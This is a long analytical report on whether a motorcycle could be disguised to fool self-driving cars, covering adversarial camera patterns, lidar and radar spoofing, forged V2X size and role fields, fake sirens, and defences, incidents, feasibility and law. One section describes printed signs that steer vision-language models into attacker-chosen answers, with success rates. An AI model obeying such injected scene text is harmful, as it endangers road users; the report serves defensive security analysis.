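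Suppose a disguise makes the camera software score a motorcycle as 0.9 car and 0.1 motorcycle. The disguise also widens the box, so that motion and size give each type 0.5. Then E = 0.4 × ln(1.8) + 0.4 × ln(5), or about 0.88, well above the threshold. But the replacement label would be a random guess between the two types. And if motion and size couldn't separate the types, a real car would produce the same score. The designers would have to accept constant false alarms about real cars or raise the threshold until the check no longer caught the disguise.

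The tests covered bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, but had no separate class for motorcycles. Attacked buses and trucks were easiest to tell from normal ones because heavy vehicles move smoothly. Bicycles and pedestrians overlapped more with their attacked versions because their bounding boxes are naturally less steady. A motorcycle would probably fall between a bicycle and a car in how easily an attack could be detected.

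On nuScenes recordings with simulated patterns, the 2026 defence restored the correct label after 92.1% of successful attacks. PhySense managed 86.5% in the same comparison, but averaged 98% in its designers' own tests. Those tests used different attacks and detectors, so both figures may be correct, but the gap is a reason to be careful with results reported by any defence's designers. When an adaptive attacker designed patterns to keep the energy low, the 2026 defence's correction rate fell from 92.1% to 72.4%.

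### Checks on lidar data

Motion can also expose objects that exist only in lidar data. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents *3D-TC2*, a system that uses motion prediction to test whether each detected object moves as a real one would. The paper reports that an early version detected more than 98% of attacks that added false cars and ran 41 times a second.

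A disguised motorcycle is harder to detect with this method than a phantom, because the attacker doesn't have to fake its motion. If an attacker added false points on both sides of the motorcycle, the combined object would accelerate, brake and turn like a vehicle. The check might still work if the false points drifted relative to the motorcycle or disappeared in some scans, because the object's width would then change from moment to moment.

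Another car's lidar can provide evidence that an object's motion can't. False laser pulses normally reach only one sensor, so the false points should be missing from a neighbouring vehicle's scan. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) propose in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* that cars share their scans by radio. For each car, the software maps the ground that an object covers or hides from view. An obstacle in one car's scan should lie entirely within the area that the other car's map marks as covered or hidden. If some of its points fall on ground that the other car can see is empty, the software reports an attack. The car then avoids only the areas that both maps mark as covered or hidden.

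The researchers tested this in Carla with two cars 20 m apart. In some tests they created a false obstacle 8 m ahead of one car, and in others they used false data to hide a pedestrian. The software identified each attack correctly. They did not test a real object with false points around it. Under their rules, though, the software would report the points beside the motorcycle as a false obstacle but keep the motorcycle itself on the map because both cars had detected it. That is safer than a check that deletes the whole object.

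The method has practical limits. A car in the next lane would clearly see the empty strip on its own side of the motorcycle, but the motorcycle would hide much of the strip on the far side. Each strip is also only half a metre wide. A one-degree error in one car's estimated heading would shift its points 30 m away by about half a metre, enough to hide the difference between the scans or create a false one. A wide panel attached to the motorcycle would appear in both scans, so the comparison would confirm that it was there. The method also assumes at most one attack at a time, so it relies on the neighbour's scan being genuine.

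### One real attack in 50,000 alarms

Even a check that is right about 95% of ordinary tracks can produce almost nothing but false alarms, because so few tracks involve an attack. Suppose one track in a million belongs to a disguised object, and a check detects 99% of disguises with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of a million tracks, it would raise

1 × 0.99 ≈ 1 real alarm

999,999 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000 false alarms

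So only about one alarm in 50,000 would be real. One in a million is only an example, because nobody knows how common attacks are. Even if one track in a thousand were attacked, about 98% of alarms would still be false.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about one in a million. At 5%, a car that tracked 1,000 objects during an hour of city driving would raise about 50 false alarms, nearly one a minute.

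Requiring two checks to agree would reduce false alarms. If checks with false-alarm rates of 5% and 1.78% made mistakes independently, both would wrongly flag roughly 890 tracks in a million, compared with 50,000 for the first check alone. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because checks that use the same camera tend to fail on the same odd vehicles. For example, a motorcycle on a trailer has a motorcycle's parts but moves like a trailer, which could confuse all the checks.

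An alarm is still useful as one piece of evidence. At these rates, it multiplies the odds of an attack by about 20 (0.99 / 0.05). That helps little if the chance of an attack starts at one in a million. But if a conflict between the camera and the lidar had already raised the chance to one in a hundred, the alarm would raise it to about one in six.

Alarms can also reveal ordinary mistakes, which are surely much more common than attacks. If the detector mislabelled 1% of objects without an attack and the check caught 90% of those errors, about 15% of alarms would point to a label that was wrong. The planner needs a warning about a wrong label whether or not anyone caused it.

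### What should the car do about an alarm?

Emergency braking would be a bad response because the car would stop needlessly tens of thousands of times for each real attack, and each stop could cause a rear-end collision. Ignoring the object would be worse, since in this case there really is a motorcycle. Man and colleagues recommend that the check report an anomaly to the planner instead of having it ignore the object.

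Automatically replacing the label is also risky. If a check were wrong about 5% of normal tracks, it could cast doubt on up to 50,000 correct labels for each disguise it caught. Replacing the label makes sense when a "person" is moving at 60 km/h, because that speed is good evidence of a vehicle. But motion doesn't reliably distinguish a car from a motorcycle, so the planner would do better to keep both possibilities open.

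A small increase in caution is easier to justify. Slowing from 20 m/s to 18 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 25 m to about 20 m for a car that brakes at 8 m/s². The self-driving car could also leave a longer gap and wait before overtaking. These responses protect the rider if the alarm is real, and a false alarm delays the car by a few seconds. With an alarm every minute, though, the delays would add up, and a human supervisor who received the alarms as warnings would soon stop paying attention.

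The car could therefore base its response on how long the conflict lasts. In examples from the 2026 defence, sharp braking by a normal vehicle briefly pushed the energy to the threshold or slightly above it. A printed pattern kept it far above the threshold for about 20 frames. The car could ignore a brief conflict, leave more room if it continued, and slow down if another sensor's data also conflicted with the label.

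## Can a vehicle claim a false identity by radio, lights, siren or lettering?

A vehicle can signal what it is by broadcasting its type and size, flashing emergency lights, sounding a siren or displaying a word such as "police". Sending a false signal is easier than changing a motorcycle's outline, lidar points or radar echo. Whether it deceives a self-driving car depends on whether the car acts on such signals and what other evidence it has.

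### A motorcycle that broadcasts a truck's dimensions

V2X ("vehicle to everything") covers radio messages between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment. The main American one is the Basic Safety Message, which the engineering society SAE International defines in its J2735 standard. In a report on the 2009 edition, the US Department of Transportation lists the message's core contents as position, heading, speed, acceleration, steering wheel angle and vehicle size, and gives its range as about 1,000 m. *J2735* (2024) still includes the message.

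The European equivalent is the Cooperative Awareness Message. Its fields include the sender's type, length, width and role, according to Wireshark's *Display Filter Reference*, which lists the fields that the network analysis program can read. The European standards body ETSI defines the format of each field. Length and width are in steps of 0.1 m, so a width of 25 means more than 2.4 m and at most 2.5 m. The role field has codes for emergency vehicles, patrol cars and taxis, among others.

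Suppose the motorcycle 30 m ahead is 2.2 m long and its radio claims to belong to a 12 m truck:

| Field | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| Type | motorcycle | heavy truck |
| Length | 22 | 120 |
| Width | 8 | 25 |

If the position in the message marks the front of the vehicle, the imaginary truck extends backwards from the motorcycle's front wheel. Its rear would be about 20 m from the self-driving car, 10 m closer than the real motorcycle. A car that relied on the message would stay farther back and leave room for a much wider vehicle.

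Working sensors would give the car good evidence against the radio message. Viewed from above, the motorcycle covers about 1.8 m² and the claimed truck 30 m², so their boxes have an intersection over union of 0.06, far below the earlier example threshold of 0.5. The software might list both vehicles or ignore the message.

The false message would be more convincing if the motorcycle were out of sight. According to NHTSA, vehicles can receive these signals around corners and in poor weather, when cameras and other sensors may not detect the sender. That is the main advantage of V2X, but the receiver also has the least evidence to check a message against in those conditions.

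### What a digital certificate proves

V2X systems use digital signatures to keep out forged messages. The sender's radio unit computes a short code from the message and a secret key. It also sends a certificate, in which a trusted authority vouches for the matching public key. The receiver uses the public key to check the code. If someone changed the width from 8 to 25 after the motorcycle signed the message, the check would fail.

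But if the motorcycle's own unit signs a message stating a width of 25, the check succeeds. The signature proves that an authorised unit sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the contents are true. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) also stresses this. A rider would need to tamper with an authorised unit or its input data. An installer could cause the same error by accidentally entering the wrong dimensions.

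A certificate can also include permissions. An authority could allow ambulances, but not ordinary motorcycles, to claim an emergency role, so that role is harder to fake than a width. Certifying dimensions is less practical because a truck's length changes when it picks up a trailer. ETSI's dictionary has a separate field for whether a trailer is present and whether the stated length includes it.

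### Checking whether the contents are plausible

After verifying the signature, the receiver can run plausibility checks, which test the message against rules about the physical world. *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019) notes that such checks are simple enough to run in real time. For example, if the radio's range is about 1 km, a message that gives the sender's position as 3 km away is probably false.

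A false size is harder to catch than a false position, because 12 m by 2.5 m is normal for a truck. The table applies some possible rules to the motorcycle's message.

| Check | Result for the false truck |
|---|---|
| Is this a possible size for a truck? | passes |
| Does the size stay the same from message to message? | passes |
| Does it accelerate like a truck? | fails if the rider accelerates hard |
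| Does its box overlap another vehicle's? | fails if another sender is less than 9.8 m behind the motorcycle |
| Do the receiver's own sensors find the same size? | fails if they can measure the motorcycle |

The acceleration check requires data on how quickly each type of vehicle can accelerate. At 5 m/s², a motorcycle reaches 20 m/s in 4 seconds, while a loaded truck accelerating at 1 m/s² takes 20 seconds. But according to *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016), methods that predict a sender's next position often use the same vehicle model for every sender. A model that allows for a motorcycle's acceleration would also accept that acceleration from a sender claiming to be a truck.

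The overlap check would work best in a queue at traffic lights, where the next car might stop 2 m behind the motorcycle and so be inside the imaginary truck. On a fast road, most traffic would be too far back to overlap it. The check also fails if the vehicle behind has no V2X radio, since it sends no position to compare.

*Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) describes a system that checks each message against rules for its type, which are stored in a shared database. The paper points out that a malicious vehicle with the same database can generate messages that pass. Comparing messages with sensor data is a stronger test, because knowing the rules doesn't let the attacker control what other cars' sensors detect.

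Cars can also send each other lists of the objects they have detected. If a neighbour reports a motorcycle where the sender claims there is a truck, the receiver knows that the two accounts conflict, but not which vehicle sent the false one. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) describes a similar case, in which an object missing from one car's list could mean that this car left it out or that another car invented it.

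### Reporting and revoking a sender

One implausible message is weak evidence of an attack, because a faulty satellite receiver can also cause a vehicle to report a wrong position. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) says a single failed check most likely doesn't establish misbehaviour. The recipient of the messages can collect several failed checks and report them to an authority, which investigates and can revoke the sender's certificate. Other vehicles then reject the sender's messages once they learn of the revocation. Van der Heijden and colleagues also describe local revocation, in which nearby vehicles use misbehaviour detection to exclude the sender.

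Revoking a rider's credentials can stop them from using the same trick every day, but it may come too late to prevent the first mistake. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 m in the five seconds it might spend collecting evidence.

Detection rates for false vehicle sizes are hard to find. Van der Heijden and colleagues created a public dataset, VeReMi, so that researchers could test detectors on the same false messages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses it to test detection of five kinds of misbehaviour, none of which involves a false size or type: a fixed false position, a constant position error, random positions, random speeds and delayed messages.

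The constant position error is the closest comparison to a false width. If a vehicle always reports itself 10 m too far forward, its movement still looks smooth and its speed still matches its changes of position. A false width is also constant and leaves the motion unchanged. Random positions are much easier to detect because the vehicle seems to jump around, so a detector's average score over all five kinds would be a poor guide to how often it would catch the false truck.

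### Do robotaxis act on these messages?

No good public evidence shows that Waymo, Zoox or Tesla robotaxis act on V2X messages from other vehicles in 2026. RobotToday's *Waymo*, a supplier directory entry, lists cameras, lidar, radar and audio receivers on the company's newest car, but no V2X radio. A directory may leave things out, so the car could still have one.

American law gives robotaxi companies little reason to depend on V2X. In January 2017, NHTSA proposed a safety standard for radio communication between vehicles, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Many vehicles broadcast nothing, so a robotaxi's cameras and other sensors must be able to detect them without radio messages. If a company did use V2X as an extra source, the false truck would matter only to the extent that the company's software let a message override or supplement sensor measurements.

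### How a car recognises an emergency vehicle

A motorcyclist could get far more room by claiming to be an emergency vehicle than by claiming to be a truck, because other traffic is supposed to get out of an emergency vehicle's way. Police forces use motorcycles, so a fake police motorcycle would already have the right shape, and the size and motion checks that might expose a motorcycle labelled as a truck wouldn't expose it.

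A camera records a flashing light as a spot that brightens and fades from frame to frame. At 36 frames per second, a light that flashes twice a second repeats every 18 frames, so software needs about half a second of video to capture one full cycle. The software can also use the colour and position of the lights, and the vehicle's paint and lettering.

Microphones can pick up a siren before the vehicle comes into view. Software looks for the siren's regular rise and fall in pitch, and can estimate its direction from differences in when the sound reaches each microphone. If two microphones are 1.5 m apart on opposite sides of the roof, sound from a siren directly to the left reaches the left one about 4.4 milliseconds earlier. Sound from straight ahead reaches both at the same time, but so does sound from straight behind, so the car needs at least one more microphone to tell the two apart.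 Echoes from buildings can make the estimated direction wrong.

A loudspeaker playing a good recording of a siren would sound much like the siren itself, and the sound would come from a definite direction, as a real siren's does. Public tests of whether this deceives a robotaxi are hard to find. A car could require lights and a siren together, but then it might fail to yield to a real ambulance hidden behind a truck. It could require a certified radio message only if every emergency vehicle carried a transmitter.

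When a car recognises an emergency vehicle, it has to yield, which can mean pulling over, stopping or turning off the road. Recent incidents suggest that choosing the right manoeuvre is difficult even when the emergency vehicle is real. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a Waymo car in the way of an ambulance heading to a deadly shooting. The car inched forward without clearing the road, and a police officer got in and drove it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to make room. The head of the local ambulance service said he didn't believe the delay had affected any patient.

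In another Austin incident, on 14 September 2026, an empty Waymo blocked a fire engine that was trying to enter a hotel driveway with its lights flashing, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. Neither account establishes whether the software failed to recognise the vehicle or recognised it and responded poorly. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) had already reported in June that the state would require operators to have licences and emergency response plans.

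These incidents put pressure on companies to make their cars yield sooner and on less evidence. That would help real ambulances but also make a false light or siren more effective. Yielding is still the better choice, because stopping for an impostor usually delays a passenger by a few seconds, while blocking an ambulance can be fatal.

### Flashing lights can hide a vehicle

The best evidence on emergency lights concerns a danger other than false identity. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) put a red and blue light bar on an ordinary Honda Civic and filmed the car for 30 seconds with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They then ran four widely used object detectors on the video.

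The detectors found the car with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off. With the lights on, confidence rose and fell with the flashes, dropping below 0.4 in three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, it went from 0.98 to 0.03. The glare changed the brightness of the whole car in the image, mainly in the dark. Adding tracking software didn't solve the problem.

The experiment didn't test whether the Civic could pass for a police car. All four detectors learned their categories from COCO, a public image collection with no separate category for police cars. The researchers also had no access to Tesla's detector. They were trying to explain 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, and they acknowledge that the real cause may be different. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency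 lights.

Flashing lights meant to make a motorcyclist look official could make some camera software stop detecting the rider at night, and a motorcycle already has less visible bodywork than a Civic.

Feldman and colleagues also built a defence. One network removes the glare, and a copy of the detector, retrained on pictures of emergency lights, runs on the cleaned image. The original detector still runs on the original image, so the system keeps its detections. For two of the detectors, the defence raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower bound by 0.33. It processed 30 to 50 frames per second, fast enough for live driving.

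### Lettering and signs that give instructions

Some newer driving research uses vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Because these models can read, writing in the scene can affect their answers. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a black-box attack to find signs that would make such a model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Their program tested different wordings and colours on a set of images and favoured the combinations that worked on the most.

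CloudTrack, a system for drones, searches for a vehicle that an operator has described. A detector finds all the cars, and a vision-language model then determines which one fits the description. The researchers had it search for a Santa Cruz police car in simulated street scenes and digitally added "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to a civilian car. In one scene, the model accepted the civilian car and rejected an unmarked police car for having no visible markings.

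The researchers also used images from nuScenes to test DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about a street scene before choosing a driving command. In a physical test, they blocked a small robotic car's path with another robot and printed a sign telling the car to proceed. The table shows how often two models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first two rows cover images that were not used to design the signs.

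| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without an attack show how often these models gave the wrong answer anyway. With no sign present, InternVL2.5 made the attacker's preferred choice in a third of the DriveLM tests, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a best result of 95.5% for the drone task, but its tables give at most 92.5%.

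The wording mattered more than the colours. In the drone task, plain lettering with well-chosen words deceived GPT-4o 87% of the time, while optimised colours with poorly chosen words never did. The model read the claim and treated it as true, much as a person might, whereas an adversarial pattern can look meaningless to a person.

None of these tests shows that a production car is vulnerable. The police-car result came from a drone tracker, and both models were general-purpose, not trained specifically for driving. The robotic car's commands were based on photographs, and it had no lidar or radar to stop it from hitting the obstacle. One GPT-4o answer included the risk of a collision, followed by a command to move forward.

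Waymo's cars are probably better protected against misleading text because they don't rely on cameras alone. One of their networks builds on Google's Gemini model, which can read, but *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the company still considered lidar and radar important to safety. Waymo has also warned against relying on a single end-to-end system because even the best AI models still "hallucinate" (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). If a sign on a stationary truck told a Waymo to proceed, the car's lidar and radar would still detect the truck.

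Those sensors would be much less useful against a motorcycle with "police" written on it, because they could confirm that it was a motorcycle but not that it belonged to the police. Ignoring all writing wouldn't be a good solution either, because a car has to read road signs and may need to follow a sign held by a road worker. Burbano and colleagues argue that the software should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the circumstances. They leave the design and testing of this defence to future work.

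## Has it been done on a public road, and how hard would it be?

A search in October 2026 found no documented case of anyone making a motorcycle register as a larger vehicle, on a public road or in a controlled test. It also found no case of malicious sensor spoofing against a self-driving car in service. The search consisted of only one web query about disguised motorcycles and three web and news queries about spoofing and pranks.

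The closest public demonstration is a video, described by The Drive, in which YouTube presenter Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y towards a wall printed with a picture of the road and landscape around it. He reached 40 mph (64 km/h) and switched on Autopilot, and the car crashed through the wall in daylight. A Lexus prototype with lidar stopped in front of it. The picture hid an obstacle from a camera system, so the test doesn't show whether a picture could make such a system mistake one type of vehicle for another.

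The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A deceived car might slow down for a few seconds and drive on. The passengers would have no reason to suspect a trick, and only the company would have the sensor data. If each attack had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the first ten did.

### What goes wrong in practice

Crash reports are better evidence of what causes harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

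| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

The review doesn't attribute any of these crashes to deceived sensors. If deception caused 4% of serious crashes and investigators always recognised it, the chance of finding no examples among these 78 would be only about 4%. But investigators might well miss it, because the most likely effect of a phantom object or a false label is unnecessary braking. If the driver behind reacted too late, the crash would look like an ordinary rear-end collision.

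Two of the rear-end collisions may have followed braking for no good reason. In one, Waymo wrote that its car had stopped because it detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", but Understanding AI notes that there may not have been one. The account contains no sign of a prank, but a fake siren could have led to the same report. Most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes also involved too much caution, such as stopping on a freeway after a routing error.

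At least one person seems to have attacked a Waymo on purpose, in a way that took no knowledge of sensors. An SUV cut in front of the Waymo, which stopped, and the SUV then backed into it twice.

Reports of minor crashes are even less informative. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far this year, 82 of them while the Waymo was stopped. More than 80% caused no apparent injuries. The crash reports the government publishes leave out the locations and many other details, so an outsider couldn't use them to tell whether a car had been deceived.

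### How hard is each method?

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's standard for cybersecurity engineering, includes a method for rating how feasible an attack is, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires and how much opportunity the attacker has to reach the target. The table applies similar criteria to five ways to disguise a motorcycle. Its entries are judgements based on the experiments in earlier sections, none of which used a disguised motorcycle.

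| Method | Knowledge of the car | Equipment | Aim | Duration | Visible to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide panel | almost none | ordinary materials | none | whole ride | yes, obviously |
| Radar reflector | whether it has radar | simple metal object | roughly backwards | whole ride | yes, if not covered |
| Optimised pattern | its software, or something similar | computer and printer | depends on angle, distance and light | while the view suits it | yes, but may pass for decoration |
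| Laser injection | its lidar's timing | specialised, custom-built | precise and continuous | seconds in road tests | beam no, equipment perhaps |
| Active radar spoofing | how its radar transmits | specialised radio | fairly loose | while in range | hardly |

The wide panel is the easiest method. It is also the most likely to work on cameras and lidar, because it makes the motorcycle wider. A reflector is nearly as easy, but it doesn't give the motorcycle a car's width or depth.

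Designing a pattern takes expertise, but copying a finished one takes very little. Making a pattern work on an unfamiliar car is difficult. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that attackers rarely know a car's exact sensors, software or current state, and that weather, lighting and sensor noise all change what the car records. They also found that attacks designed without knowledge of a system's internals (black-box) are usually weaker than those designed with it (white-box).

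Laser attacks require the most engineering. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested them against a car moving at 60 km/h, starting from 110 m away. In earlier tests, the target car moved at no more than 5 km/h, except in one where the two vehicles travelled side by side. The new attack hid an object from the lidar at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance. The car takes about 5 seconds to go from 110 m to 20 m away.

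The laser aimed automatically, but at 100 m, small flaws in the optics or delays in the motor could make it miss by several metres. The researchers also assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. A motorcyclist riding ahead could stay near the car for much longer than 5 seconds, but would need equipment that held its aim while the motorcycle leaned and vibrated.

The same team tested the whole attack, from laser to collision. A vehicle driven by the Autoware software failed to detect a mock car in front of it and hit it. The test ran at 5 km/h to avoid damage. According to Sato and colleagues, the experiments took place on a private road with people kept away, and anyone who might be exposed to the laser wore protective goggles. On a public road, the laser could endanger bystanders' eyes as well as traffic.

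Radar spoofing needs less precise aim than laser injection. In *Tricking LIDARS and robocars* (2015), Brad Templeton, a software developer who writes about self-driving cars, wrote that radar is far easier to spoof than lidar, and that Jonathan Petit, whose team had recently spoofed a lidar, agreed. But spoofing radar isn't necessarily a better way to disguise a vehicle, since false echoes sent from a motorcycle don't make the motorcycle seem wider.

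### Do laboratory attacks work on cars people can buy?

Few attacks have been tested in the real world, and fewer still on commercial cars. The best evidence on how well attacks carry over to commercial cars concerns traffic signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sign-hiding methods on four car models from leading brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025.

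The researchers designed patterns using two publicly available detectors, put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove each car past at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, three times each. In 28 of the 30, the car recognised the sign every time. Both of the others hid the stop sign from the same car model in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

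An attack that fails in three runs may still work occasionally. One with a 30% chance of success would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The study also shows that a product can be seriously vulnerable to an attack with a low average success rate. One of the two successful attacks had worked less than 20% of the time on unfamiliar software in its designers' tests, but it worked every time on this car.

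Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore succeed every time the software has a chance to detect it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack has a probability p of working at each of n independent moments, then

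chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of creating one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the chances are about 3% and 97%.

The researchers then used outdoor measurements of printed signs to recalculate the success of published attacks on research software. The table shows the results for one method that can both hide stop signs from the software and make it detect ones that aren't there.

| Result | White-box | Black-box |
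|---|---|---|
| Hiding a sign, averaged over distances | 87% | 39% |
| Hiding a sign from a car that remembers | 45% | 12% |
| Creating a sign for a car that remembers | 88% | 64% |

A car can remember a sign at a fixed location, but a motorcycle moves, so the car's tracker has to keep updating its label. If the tracker takes a majority vote over five independent moments, weak disguises would succeed less often and strong ones more often. A disguise that works 30% of the time at each moment would win only about 16% of votes, while one that works 80% of the time would win about 94%.

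The sign study suggests that a pattern's success on research software is a poor guide to whether it would work on a particular commercial car. Its results can't be used to estimate a success rate for motorcycles. The study tested driver-assistance cameras rather than robotaxis with several kinds of sensor, and the researchers tried to hide signs from the cars rather than change what the signs appeared to say.

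Other tests did change a sign's apparent meaning. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that a black-box attack using altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. Fortune (2020) covered a test in which the security company McAfee misled a Tesla by putting electrical tape on a speed-limit sign. These results show that a production car can be made to misclassify an object, at least when the object is a flat printed sign.

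### Is it worth defending against?

Templeton's argument for not worrying much has held up fairly well. He was responding to Petit's 2015 laboratory study, *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, which used commodity hardware to jam and spoof a lidar and to blind a camera. Templeton accepted that the attack was real, but thought few people would bother. The attacker has to be near the car, might get caught, affects only a few cars at a time and gains little except amusement. They could also make a self-driving car brake by throwing a ball into the road. He worried far more about remote computer intrusions, which could affect cars everywhere.

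A reader commenting on Templeton's article raised a question similar to the one about the motorcycle. The reader imagined a driver raising a sheet of plywood above the roof, so that the vehicle looked too tall for the bridge ahead and the car behind predicted a crash. Templeton replied that slowing down for such events would not be a big problem if they were rare. In another reply, he wrote that it was tolerable for pranksters to make cars stop occasionally, as long as the cars did nothing unsafe.

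He also correctly expected that lidars with unpredictable timing would turn a carefully shaped phantom into noise. But he thought attacks would usually cause needless braking. The later experiments that hid cars from lidar are harder to dismiss, because a car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle can hit it at full speed.

Security researchers say some attacks need very little skill or access. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Fortune that an attacker doesn't have to get into the system. "You just have to access the world that we're in," she said. She wanted self-driving cars to pass a "vision test". Yahia and colleagues used mirrors, which need no electronics or custom manufacturing, and the University of Florida team distorted distance estimates with simple stripes.

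Such methods weaken Templeton's point about scale. A laser affects the cars near it, but others could copy a published pattern by printing it, and thousands of cars may run the same software. Alvaro Cardenas, whose team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied misleading signs, told The Decoder that researchers should design defences "before those weaknesses are exploited" (*A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*). Ismail (2026) interprets the same work more cautiously in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writing that misleading signs don't necessarily endanger existing cars yet, but that makers should prepare as they adopt AI models that can read.

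The sceptics have the stronger case on disguised motorcycles, because the rider gains little, the effect is unreliable and a wide panel is simpler than any electronic method. The researchers' case is stronger for attacks that hide vehicles. Many of the same defences would help against both, including sensors that reject false signals and software that responds safely to conflicting data, so a company has reason to build these defences even if it doesn't expect disguised motorcycles.

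### What makers have to do

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for approving new vehicles in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its protections and monitor attacks on cars already in use. They must report the monitoring results to the approval authority at least once a year.

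The regulation lists false V2X messages, false satellite-positioning messages and sensor interference among its threats, so manufacturers have good reason to consider laser and radar spoofing. But it has no standard test with disguised vehicles and doesn't limit how often a car may mislabel what it sees.

ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers can do the risk assessment. For a threat such as false lidar points, they rate the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack, combine the two into a risk level, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept that risk. Two companies could follow the standard and reach different decisions about the same attack. The standard isn't a law, but makers often use it to help show that they meet Regulation 155.

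The United States doesn't use the UN approval system. Makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which tests resistance to sensor spoofing. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance describes the danger more specifically than the UN regulation does, naming lidar and radar spoofing, altered road signs and attempts to trigger mistakes in machine-learning software. The guidance is voluntary. A 2025 Commerce Department rule is binding, but it restricts self-driving and connectivity technology linked to China or Russia and sets no test for sensors.

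NHTSA can still act after a weakness becomes known, because makers must recall vehicles with safety defects. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers broke into a Jeep's computers and took control of it remotely. It is less clear when a car that can be fooled by a printed pattern would count as defective, especially if the pattern worked only at certain angles.

### What the law says about the person doing it

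Which laws apply depends on the method. In the United States, transmitting false radar signals on a public road would generally violate the Communications Act, which prohibits unauthorised transmissions and deliberate interference with authorised radio signals. The Act doesn't cover laser light. Some states ban devices that jam police speed lasers, but a law limited to police equipment wouldn't apply to a robotaxi's lidar. Prosecutors could still bring charges for general offences such as reckless endangerment or criminal damage if the laser put people at risk or caused a crash.

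The law is clearer on impersonation. US states make it a crime to impersonate a police officer and restrict who may use emergency lights and sirens. A motorcyclist who used them to make a robotaxi pull over could break those laws even if no human driver was fooled. Broadcasting a truck's dimensions by V2X is less familiar, and its legality might depend on whether the rider tampered with the radio and what harm followed.

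It is also uncertain whether showing a car a misleading pattern counts as hacking. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers unauthorised access to computers and some kinds of deliberate damage to them. A pattern on a jacket affects the output of the car's computer but doesn't give the rider access to it in the ordinary sense. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, a 2018 essay by legal and computer-security researchers, argued that the law left the question unsettled.

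A passive disguise is the hardest to prohibit, because riders already wear patterned jackets, fit reflectors and carry wide loads for ordinary reasons. Existing rules would prohibit some versions, such as a panel that covered the number plate or lights or exceeded the width limit for loads. Otherwise, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the rider intended to cause harm or recklessly created a danger. That would be difficult if the only effect was that a robotaxi left the motorcycle more room.
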